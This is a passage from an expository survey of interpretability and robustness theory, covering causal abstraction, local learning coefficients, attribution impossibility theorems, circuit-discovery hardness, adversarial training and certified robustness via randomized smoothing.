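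Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is valid only on the sets where the match holds. An earlier study of BERT by Geiger, Richardson and Potts, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), found four such sets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. A set found this way is a list with no rule for deciding whether a new sentence belongs to it, so the explanation might be true of the listed examples and still be of little help with a new sentence.

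### From the tested inputs to the next one

An engineer who has checked every pair of digits knows exactly what the adding network will do with any three digits and how it will respond if someone swaps its stored sum for another. But in this case no inputs are left untested. With a larger range of inputs, the engineer needs either a proof or a test on a sample of them.

A sample supports a statistical conclusion about new inputs drawn in the same way, but its size is easy to overestimate. The million pairs in the BERT experiment came from only 1,000 examples. If the explanation fails on one sentence in 5,000, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen sentences include no failures is $(1 - 1/5000)^{1000}$, or about 82%. Making more pairs from the same sentences wouldn't lower that chance.

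A network that follows an algorithm on the tested inputs may not follow it on others. The algorithm "add $a$ and $b$, then add $c$" works for numbers of any size, but the adding network may have learned something that works only for digits, for instance by storing 19 separate patterns for the sums from 0 to 18. Tests on digits might not distinguish the two. The map also gives no meaning to activations that never occurred in the tested runs, and an adversarial input may well produce some. Tests on ordinary inputs also do not rule out an attack that works through the units the map leaves out.

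The explanation is still useful because it helps the engineer choose which inputs to test. Someone who knows that a network stores a running sum can try inputs that make the sum unusually large, which nobody would think to try from the outputs alone. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), approximate abstraction is the realistic goal for large language models, so an engineer should expect explanations of them to have exceptions.

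### Counting the weights that work almost as well

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. It doesn't predict which of two algorithms training will produce when both fit the training data equally well. Singular learning theory makes that prediction, at least for an idealised form of learning. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory using algebraic geometry and set it out in a 2009 book.

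One way a model can be *singular* is for different weights to produce the same function. Suppose a network outputs $w_1 w_2 x$. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both multiply the input by 6, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Large networks contain many such redundancies, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose a better guide. Start from weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the *loss*, the average error that training reduces. Then allow the loss to be slightly higher, by up to a tolerance $\epsilon$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights that stay within it. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and the *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$ describes how fast:

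$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

(In some cases there is an extra logarithmic factor.)

With one weight, the volume is a length. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$. This interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Reducing the tolerance $\epsilon$ from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 makes the first interval 100 times shorter, from 0.02 to 0.0002, but the second only 10 times shorter, from 0.2 to 0.02. The second shrinks less because $w^4$ is much flatter near its minimum.

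A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby weights do almost equally well, so the solution takes less information to specify. Halving a small tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits to the information needed to specify the acceptable weights. In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is always $d/2$, but singular models can have much lower values. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, for which $\lambda$ is 1/4. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ also has two weights, but its $\lambda$ is 1. In the first example, when either weight is zero, the other can change without affecting the loss.

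These examples are much simpler than a chatbot. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, which argues for this kind of work, compares it to algebraic topology, where students have to spend a long time on details such as the boundary of a triangle before they can say anything interesting about complicated shapes. The essay also concedes that rigorous mathematics is slow, that much of the early work may lead nowhere, and that trained networks might not suit mathematical description the way physics does.

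### What the coefficient predicts about learning

The idealised learner is a Bayesian one. Instead of settling on one set of weights, it gives every set a probability according to how well it explains the data. Watanabe's formula compares different regions of weights by their *free energy*, which after $n$ examples is approximately

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss at the best point of the region. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. With few examples, a simple but inaccurate solution can win. As $n$ grows, the first term grows much faster than the second, and at some point the learner may switch abruptly to a solution that is more accurate and more complex.

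Zhongtian Chen and colleagues calculated the losses and coefficients for a toy network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. One solution arranges five of the inputs in a pentagon, with a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7. Another arranges all six in a hexagon, with a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds 1/2 to the coefficient. If one puts these values into the formula and ignores the smaller terms, the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at about 450 examples.

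According to *Patterning* (2026), when two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian inference chooses between them based only on their coefficients. With 10,000 examples and coefficients of 7 and 8.5, it would favour the simpler solution, which has the lower coefficient, by a factor of roughly $10{,}000^{1.5}$, or a million.

Real networks learn by small adjustments to a single set of weights, and it isn't clear how far the Bayesian results apply to them. Learning coefficients are also hard to calculate. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), exact values generally require a separate mathematical analysis for each model, and in some cases one available formula gives a value far from the known one.

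Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the coefficient. Their program lets the weights wander randomly near $w^*$, with a pull towards low loss and another back towards $w^*$, and records the average loss $\bar L$ along the way. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\,\big(\bar L - L(w^*)\big).$$

For the loss $w^2$, when the pull back to $w^*$ is weak, the average excess loss is $\log n / 2n$ and the formula gives the correct value, 1/2. Lau and colleagues also found the estimates accurate for a simplified type of network with up to 100 million weights, for which the true coefficients are known. However, the program's settings must let the weights move far enough to explore the whole minimum but not so far that they reach a neighbouring one, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains.

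### Five stages in a language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used this estimate to follow a small language model, with about 3 million weights, through training. They estimated the coefficient at many points in training and used its plateaus, where it briefly stopped rising or falling, to divide training into five stages. After identifying the stages, they checked what the model had learned in each.

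In the first stage, which lasted 900 steps, the model learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which. In the second, up to step 6,500, it learned common longer phrases and began to use information about word order. In the third and fourth, up to step 17,000, it developed an *induction circuit*, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared, the circuit predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. The components that attend to the previous token began to form in the third stage, and those that complete the circuit formed in the fourth.

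The team used the coefficient to find these boundaries without specifying in advance what to look for, and it found similar ones when it repeated the training from different random starting weights. This is decent evidence that the coefficient tracks something real. But Hoogland and colleagues describe the match as rough and say they have not shown a causal connection. They found no significant change in the fifth stage, and the later *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists that stage as unexplained. There is also no full theoretical account of why the coefficient fell during the third stage. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training isn't at one.

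### A better average and a worse outlier

The theory does allow a conclusion about untested inputs, though only about their average. The free energy is the Bayesian learner's total surprise at the data so far, so the expected loss on one more example is the difference

$$F_{n+1} - F_n \approx L + \lambda\,[\log(n+1) - \log n] \approx L + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

With a coefficient of 8.5 and 1,000 examples, the learner's average loss on new examples is about 0.0085 above the best it could reach with that solution. This estimate is at most a rough guide for a conventionally trained network. It also holds only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and it gives no information about any particular input.

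An engineer can use the coefficient more safely as an alarm. If it starts to change during training, the model may be acquiring a new ability, which is a reason to test it again. The engineer still has to find out what changed, perhaps with interchange interventions.

A model's coefficient can fall while the model becomes less robust. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its coefficient fell markedly and its predictions on typical inputs kept improving, but it became worse at learning from sequences with unusually large numbers. The coefficient depends on the average loss over the training distribution, where such sequences are rare, so it reflected the model becoming simpler without revealing that the model had also become more fragile.

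## What these theories cannot settle about a network

Causal abstraction tests whether an algorithm describes a network, but more than one algorithm may pass. Researchers have since proved several results about what such tests can't establish. These results concern circuits and algorithms, the scores that medical researchers and others use to explain single predictions, and how long it takes to find an explanation. Like Minsky and Papert's proof about the perceptron, each result holds only under its assumptions.

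### Two circuits in four units

A mechanistic explanation has to identify an algorithm and where in the network it runs. Many researchers start with the location. They look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can perform the task on its own, and then work out what it computes. A network may contain more than one such circuit for the same task.

A made-up network with four hidden units shows why. It should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a problem a perceptron can't solve. The OR unit is active when at least one input is 1, and the AND unit when both are. The "only first" unit is active when only the first input is 1, and the "only second" unit when only the second is. The output unit computes OR − AND + "only first" + "only second" and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

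| Inputs | OR | AND | Only first | Only second | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter can switch off either pair of units, OR and AND or the two "only" units, and the other pair still gives the right output for every input. The two pairs use different algorithms. OR and AND check for "at least one but not both", while the "only" units check for "the first alone or the second alone". Of the 16 possible choices of which units to keep, 6 give the right output every time, but only these two pairs have no superfluous unit.

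A researcher who found the OR–AND pair and tested it on every possible input would describe that circuit correctly but still misunderstand the network. If an operator removed the pair to disable the behaviour, the behaviour would not change.

Interchange interventions do reveal this particular problem. Suppose an experimenter runs the whole network on (1, 0) but replaces the OR unit's value with its value from a run on (0, 0). The total falls from 2 to 1 and the output stays 1, although "at least one but not both" predicts 0.

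But the stricter test also leaves ambiguity. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, and one of its layers stores the inputs in three separate units. Replacing the values of $a$ and $b$ in that layer with those from another input gives exactly the results expected if the network first compared $a$ with $b$ and then brought in $c$. Replacing $b$ and $c$ supports "compare $b$ with $c$ first" equally well, and replacing $a$ and $c$ supports the remaining order. Each hypothesis passes all 64 tests (8 base inputs times 8 source inputs). *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) credits Méloux and colleagues with the general finding that researchers can align many algorithms with the same network.

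Two explanations of a network can both be true when one is a less detailed version of the other, just as "the baker is at home" and "somebody is at home" can both be true. When two explanations conflict, it is best to judge them by what they predict. For example, the two circuits in the four-unit network predict different results if the OR unit is removed, so an experiment can test both, and here it shows that neither is complete. If two explanations make the same predictions for every change an operator might ever make to the network, the operator can use either, but there are far more possible changes than anyone has tested.

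### A map that does the network's work

Geiger and colleagues allowed the map between network and algorithm to be non-linear. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens when the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as all sentences and all digital pictures can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
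- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units in the right places to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

They then prove that *any* algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, as long as the experimenter swaps only values that actual inputs can produce.

The three-input network is an example of this. Its layer stores $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately, so no single unit there records whether $a$ and $b$ differ. But an experimenter can also describe the layer using $b$, $c$ and a new quantity $u$, which is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ. This map is reversible because $u$ and $b$ determine $a$.

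Suppose the base input is (1, 0, 1), where $u$ is 1, and the source is (1, 1, 0), where $u$ is 0. The experimenter copies the source's $u$ into the base run and translates the result back into activations. With $u = 0$ and $b = 0$, the first unit must be 0, so the activations become (0, 0, 1) and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. All 64 pairs match in the same way. But the first unit was 1 in *both* runs, and the swap set it to 0 because the map itself computes the comparison of $a$ with $b$ and changes the network's activations to fit the result.

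A theorem of this kind might have no practical importance if nobody could find such maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. Distributed alignment search normally adjusts a rotation until the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network of up to ten layers.

They began with the puzzle about two matching pairs from the previous section. With linear maps, the algorithm matched a trained network well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network stores its intermediate results. With the flexible map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer singled out any of them. The flexible map also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

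They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on continuing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks a name accordingly. With flexible maps, it matched untrained models of every size on 100% of the test swaps. The two smallest models did not learn the task even when fully trained. The algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately than with their untrained versions.

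The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they violate its last assumption. Their perfect score is an experimental result, and the natural explanation is that the map itself learned to solve the task. Using the same sentence as both base and source would still expose this, because the inverse of a reversible map then undoes the map, and the untrained model gives its own useless answer.

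Flexible maps sometimes failed. On the puzzle, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that only copies the first shape and leaves all the comparing until later. Its score stayed around 50% with every kind of map. They suspect their map was too small for this algorithm, since the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that anyone can train it.

One response is to restrict the class of explanations, for instance to linear maps. On the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy, while an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. But requiring linear maps assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they encode some concepts in other ways. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.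 Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view in this case but admit that they can't justify it formally. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

A better reply, and I think the more useful one in practice, comes from new data and cannot be derived from the map's form.

When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the score was low. The 100% scores had also come from new sentences, but those used names from the training data. So the test data has to differ from the training data in a way that would lower the score of a memorised explanation but not a real one, and holding back examples at random isn't enough to ensure this.

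### The same score for opposite models

*Feature attribution* gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. (In this literature, a "feature" is one entry of the input, such as an applicant's income or a single pixel, rather than something the network represents internally.) SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two of the most popular methods. Both compare the model's output with its output on a *baseline*, such as an all-black picture or the training data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that both of these share:

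- A *complete* method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- A *linear* method has to treat each entry on its own when the model is just a sum of separate functions of the entries.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. Completeness requires income's attribution score to equal the output for the applicant minus the output for the baseline. If the approval probability is 0.3 at a baseline income of $20,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's income of $50,000, the score is 0.3. One model with these outputs might rise steadily with income, while another might peak at 0.7 for $40,000 and be falling by $50,000. Both give income the same score, but a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second. Linearity extends this result to any number of inputs, because a model can be a sum of functions like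 these.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such bent functions, as neural networks are. Suppose a user applies any rule at all for deciding from the score whether the model rises or falls nearby. Call the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model its *specificity* and its worst-case chance of recognising a falling one its *sensitivity*. Then

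$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss gets 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule has a better guarantee than a coin.

In a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took a score near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' relative risk of dying. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a zero score does not in general imply this.

A method that fails in the worst case can still be reliable on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well each method predicted whether raising an input entry would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that entry at all. They could check the predictions by changing the entry and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every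 case. Simpler methods, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the input itself), sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

Their own reply is to ask a narrower question and put it to the model directly. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its input, and a user wants to know whether altering an entry by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, $n$ randomly chosen trials detect a sensitive model with probability at least

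$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^n,$$

which is 92% after only five trials, with no false alarms. For ten entries at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they need roughly 20,000 trials. That is affordable, but the cost grows exponentially. At the same rate, twenty pixels would take about 200 million.

Another reply is to change what receives a score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a proof that scores for single entries can fail even on extremely simple functions if some entries are correlated, along with a positive result for scores given to groups of entries. Correlation causes trouble for rankings too. If two entries carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when a developer retrains and gets the other model. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of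 them, or decline to rank the pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this into a general theorem with a four-line proof, which a computer has checked. (The check confirms the reasoning, not that any particular dataset contains such a pair.)

### The price of finding a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how much computation it takes to find circuits. They say the search is motivated by the hope that networks might implement their abilities through *small* circuits. The four-unit network had 16 possible circuits. A 40-unit network has about a trillion, which a program could test in 13 days at a million per second. With 80 units, the same program would need about 38 billion years.

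A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A list of 80 names has vastly more possible orders than that, but a computer sorts it instantly because it doesn't have to try them all. Circuit-finding may have no such shortcut. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023), a talk abstract that preceded the 2025 paper, reports a proof that the task remains intrinsically hard even if many other obstacles disappear, and that approximation doesn't remove the difficulty.

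Such proofs usually rely on a program that can quickly turn any logical formula into an equivalent network. A method that quickly answered certain questions about every network would therefore also quickly answer them about every formula. Computer scientists have spent decades looking for fast ways to answer the hard questions about formulas without success, and most believe that none exist.

Asking only about realistic inputs doesn't always make a question easier to answer. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies which parts of an input explain an output, rather than circuits. It proves that many questions of this kind stay in the same class of difficulty when the model, or the program that decides which inputs are realistic, is an ordinary layered network.

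Hardness proofs of this type concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on *every* network, including those built to be difficult, but trained networks may be easier. Barez and colleagues describe circuits that researchers have found in real language models, including one for the Juana-and-Kristi task. In the four-unit network, an experimenter can find *a* circuit quickly by removing each unit in turn and leaving it out if the outputs stay right, which takes one round of tests per unit. Trying to remove OR and AND first leaves the "only" units, while trying the "only" units first leaves OR and AND. This method therefore does not guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or the only one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to combine automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

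Developers can also make the search easier by training models to be more readable. Barez and colleagues list methods that push most of a model's weights, active features or attention links to zero. If training had penalised unnecessary units, the four-unit network would probably have ended up with only one of its two pairs, which would have removed much of the ambiguity. But such training only helps explain the new model, not the one a company has already deployed.

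### What the failures imply about order

The complaint by Moshkovitz and colleagues that researchers invented methods before they had definitions is only partly true of attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients had foundations, and people often recommended them because they provably satisfied axioms such as completeness. But the axioms were about making scores add up to a meaningful total, which has little to do with whether an applicant should earn more. Users relied on the scores for such questions anyway, often without stating the questions precisely. Other researchers had proposed formal versions of the task, or proved that the scores fail in particular cases. Bilodeau and colleagues stated the users' questions exactly, which let them prove that the scores can't reliably answer those questions for any input, and propose a crude method that can answer some.

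Causal abstraction started from a much better question, but in its most general form its definition excludes almost nothing. Most researchers had avoided this problem by using linear maps, which the definition didn't require. With an unrestricted map, researchers can choose nearly any ontology and still get a perfect score, although Wentworth says that they don't get to choose it. A theorem showed how much depended on using linear maps, and experiments on untrained models showed that the problem also occurs in practice.

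These limits do not prove that networks cannot be understood. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to skeptics that networks are closed, deterministic systems that humans built, and should be easier to study than living things. Potts, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on causal abstraction, wants much deeper theoretical work and wants exploratory experiments to continue alongside it.

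The results support a modest version of the theory-first approach, in which researchers say what an explanation is for before they build a method to produce it. They also give reason not to trust a set of axioms merely because it came before the method. Researchers need to test a proposed foundation on cases where the right answer is known. An untrained network is an easy case to set up, because it has not learned an algorithm for choosing between Juana and Kristi.

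## The theory of robustness and its limits

Robustness researchers agreed on a basic definition much earlier than interpretability researchers did. A network is robust if its answer stays the same under every permitted change to its input. Developers can aim for this in training and sometimes prove it afterwards. Theorists have also used the definition to calculate how much accuracy a network loses by being robust, and how much more data and how much larger a network robustness requires, with some discouraging results.

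### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the definition into a goal for training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are. Their version first lets an attacker alter each picture in the worst permitted way:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

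Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its label, and $\delta$ for a change to the picture, chosen from the permitted set $S$. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the developer solves the outer minimization. For small colour photographs, $S$ usually contains every change that alters each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

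Small changes to each pixel are hard to see, but their effects on a model's output can add up. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If somebody moves every number up or down by 8/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.017. An attacker who matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight shifts the total by 0.96, about 55 times as much.

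The attacker's best change is obvious for this model but not for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues search for it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The program calculates which way to change each number in the picture to increase the loss, takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back into the permitted set if it falls outside, and repeats. The developer then trains the network on the altered pictures. This is *adversarial training*, which is still the most widely studied family of defences.

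PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, even when another change to the input would raise the loss much more. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but their losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

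If the loss were small for every change in $S$, no permitted attack could succeed, but PGD may not find the worst change. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that limit. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks, with its weights unchanged, scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps.

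True robust accuracy lies between the share of inputs that a developer can certify and the share that survives the best known attack. The certified share may understate robust accuracy because a certification method can fail to find a proof for an input that is in fact safe.

### A proof from noise

In 2019 most certification methods did not work on networks large enough for ImageNet, but randomised smoothing did because it treats the network as a black box. Other researchers had already proposed it and proved weaker guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for normally distributed noise.

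The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, and has the network classify them all. The most common answer becomes the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier. Suppose the network gives this answer with probability at least $p_A$ and any other answer with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

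can alter the smoothed answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability $p$.

For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and 10% "cat". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

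The proof is based on the worst network behaviour that those two percentages allow. An attacker who moves the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. In the worst case, the 10% labelled "cat" all lie on the side the attacker is moving towards, behind a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.3, the share of dogs falls to about 75%. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and beyond that the majority may change. Any other arrangement would leave "dog" with a larger share after the same move. Since a network with this boundary could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two percentages alone.

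Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one number in the picture by 163 of the 255 steps, or a hundred numbers by 16 steps each. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers of a typical ImageNet picture, each moves by less than half a step. The radius doesn't cover the usual attack on CIFAR-10, which can move all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, a change with a length of 1.74.

The percentages are estimates. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture for ImageNet, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The program declines to answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker can deliberately cause that.

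On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they certified correct answers for 49% of the pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The smoothed classifier that did best at radius 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the one that did best at radius 3 labelled only 44% correctly.

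The theorem assumes nothing about the network. Cohen and colleagues thought sophisticated reasoning about a large network's decision boundaries was computationally infeasible, and smoothing makes it unnecessary. This counts against the view that robustness must wait for an explanation of how networks work. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the network inside it may be as fragile as before.

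### Scores in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 robust models with standard ones. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack, which is a large improvement on the 45.8% of 2017. But none of the listed models is from after 2024, and the averages are much lower:

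| Pictures and permitted change | Robust models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy, attacked | Mean difference from similar standard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each number by 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each number by 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each number by 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

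The last column compares accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of standard models of the same design, or of a closely related one where Bunzel had no figure for the same design.

These scores depend heavily on the size of the permitted change. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PGD training of a fairly small network gave a robust accuracy of 47% for changes of up to 8/255, 22% for 16/255 and 11% for 32/255. The scores also depend on how the change is measured. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across ten models attacked under several measures.

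More computing power probably won't close the gap to 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a scaling law to their loss under attack. In simplified form:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first two terms shrink as developers add parameters ($N$) and training pictures ($D$), but $E$ remains. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Human-level performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

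The researchers then showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. The attack had changed about one picture in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. For example, people disagreed with the label "horse" on an altered picture of a horse. The study was small, but it points to a fault in the test. The usual definition of robustness still treats the original label as correct for such pictures, so a network that saw them as people do would be counted as fragile.

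Certified scores are harder to summarise because researchers certify against different kinds of change. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold. It considers changes to a picture whose absolute values add up to no more than a set limit. The best earlier method in its comparison certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a limit of 0.5 and 29.2% at a limit of 3.

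Certificates also tend to understate robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a program that uses a language model to detect network attacks. The program's certified accuracy was up to 30 points below its measured robustness. Part of that gap arises because the certified figure counts ordinary mistakes as failures, while the measured figure excludes them. The certificates also relied on only 200 noisy copies.

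*LipNeXt* (2026) takes a different approach and designs networks whose output provably can't change too fast, with models of up to a billion parameters or more. Its certificates hold with certainty. For security-critical uses, it rejects even smoothing's small chance of a false certificate. (Exact verification, which checks a finished network directly, has its own difficulties with size.)

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

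Bunzel found only two robust models that beat the standard model with the same design on unaltered pictures, both by less than half a point. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had offered an explanation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a simple classification task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust, however much data it learns from.

Each example in the task belongs to class + or class −. One strong entry is 1 or −1 and indicates the right class with probability $p$, say 95%. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for class + and −0.03 for class −. A single weak entry barely helps identify the class, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it indicates the right class 99.9% of the time.

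An attacker who can move every entry by 0.06 can make the weak entries look exactly like those of the other class. The strong entry hardly changes. Consider the examples whose strong entry indicates + and whose weak entries indicate −. In unaltered data they belong to class − and make up 5% of it. Under attack they belong to class + and make up 95% of it. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so for every point of accuracy it gives up on the first, it gains at most 19 points on the second. In general, if a classifier has an accuracy of $1 - \delta$ on unaltered data,

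$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and 99% accuracy, $\delta$ is 0.01 and robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that ignores the weak entries scores 95% with or without the attack. So even in a task designed to show the conflict, a developer could get nearly all the available robustness by giving up about five points of accuracy.

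Critics objected that real pictures differ from the task. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that some of the altered points in the task aren't proper adversarial examples. If the strong entry was already misleading, all the evidence points to the other class after the attack, and a sensible observer would change the answer too.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in at least one pixel value. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031, so an altered training image stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other. A classifier that always chose the nearest class would therefore label it correctly. They proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes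 are this well separated, and concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and isn't inherent.

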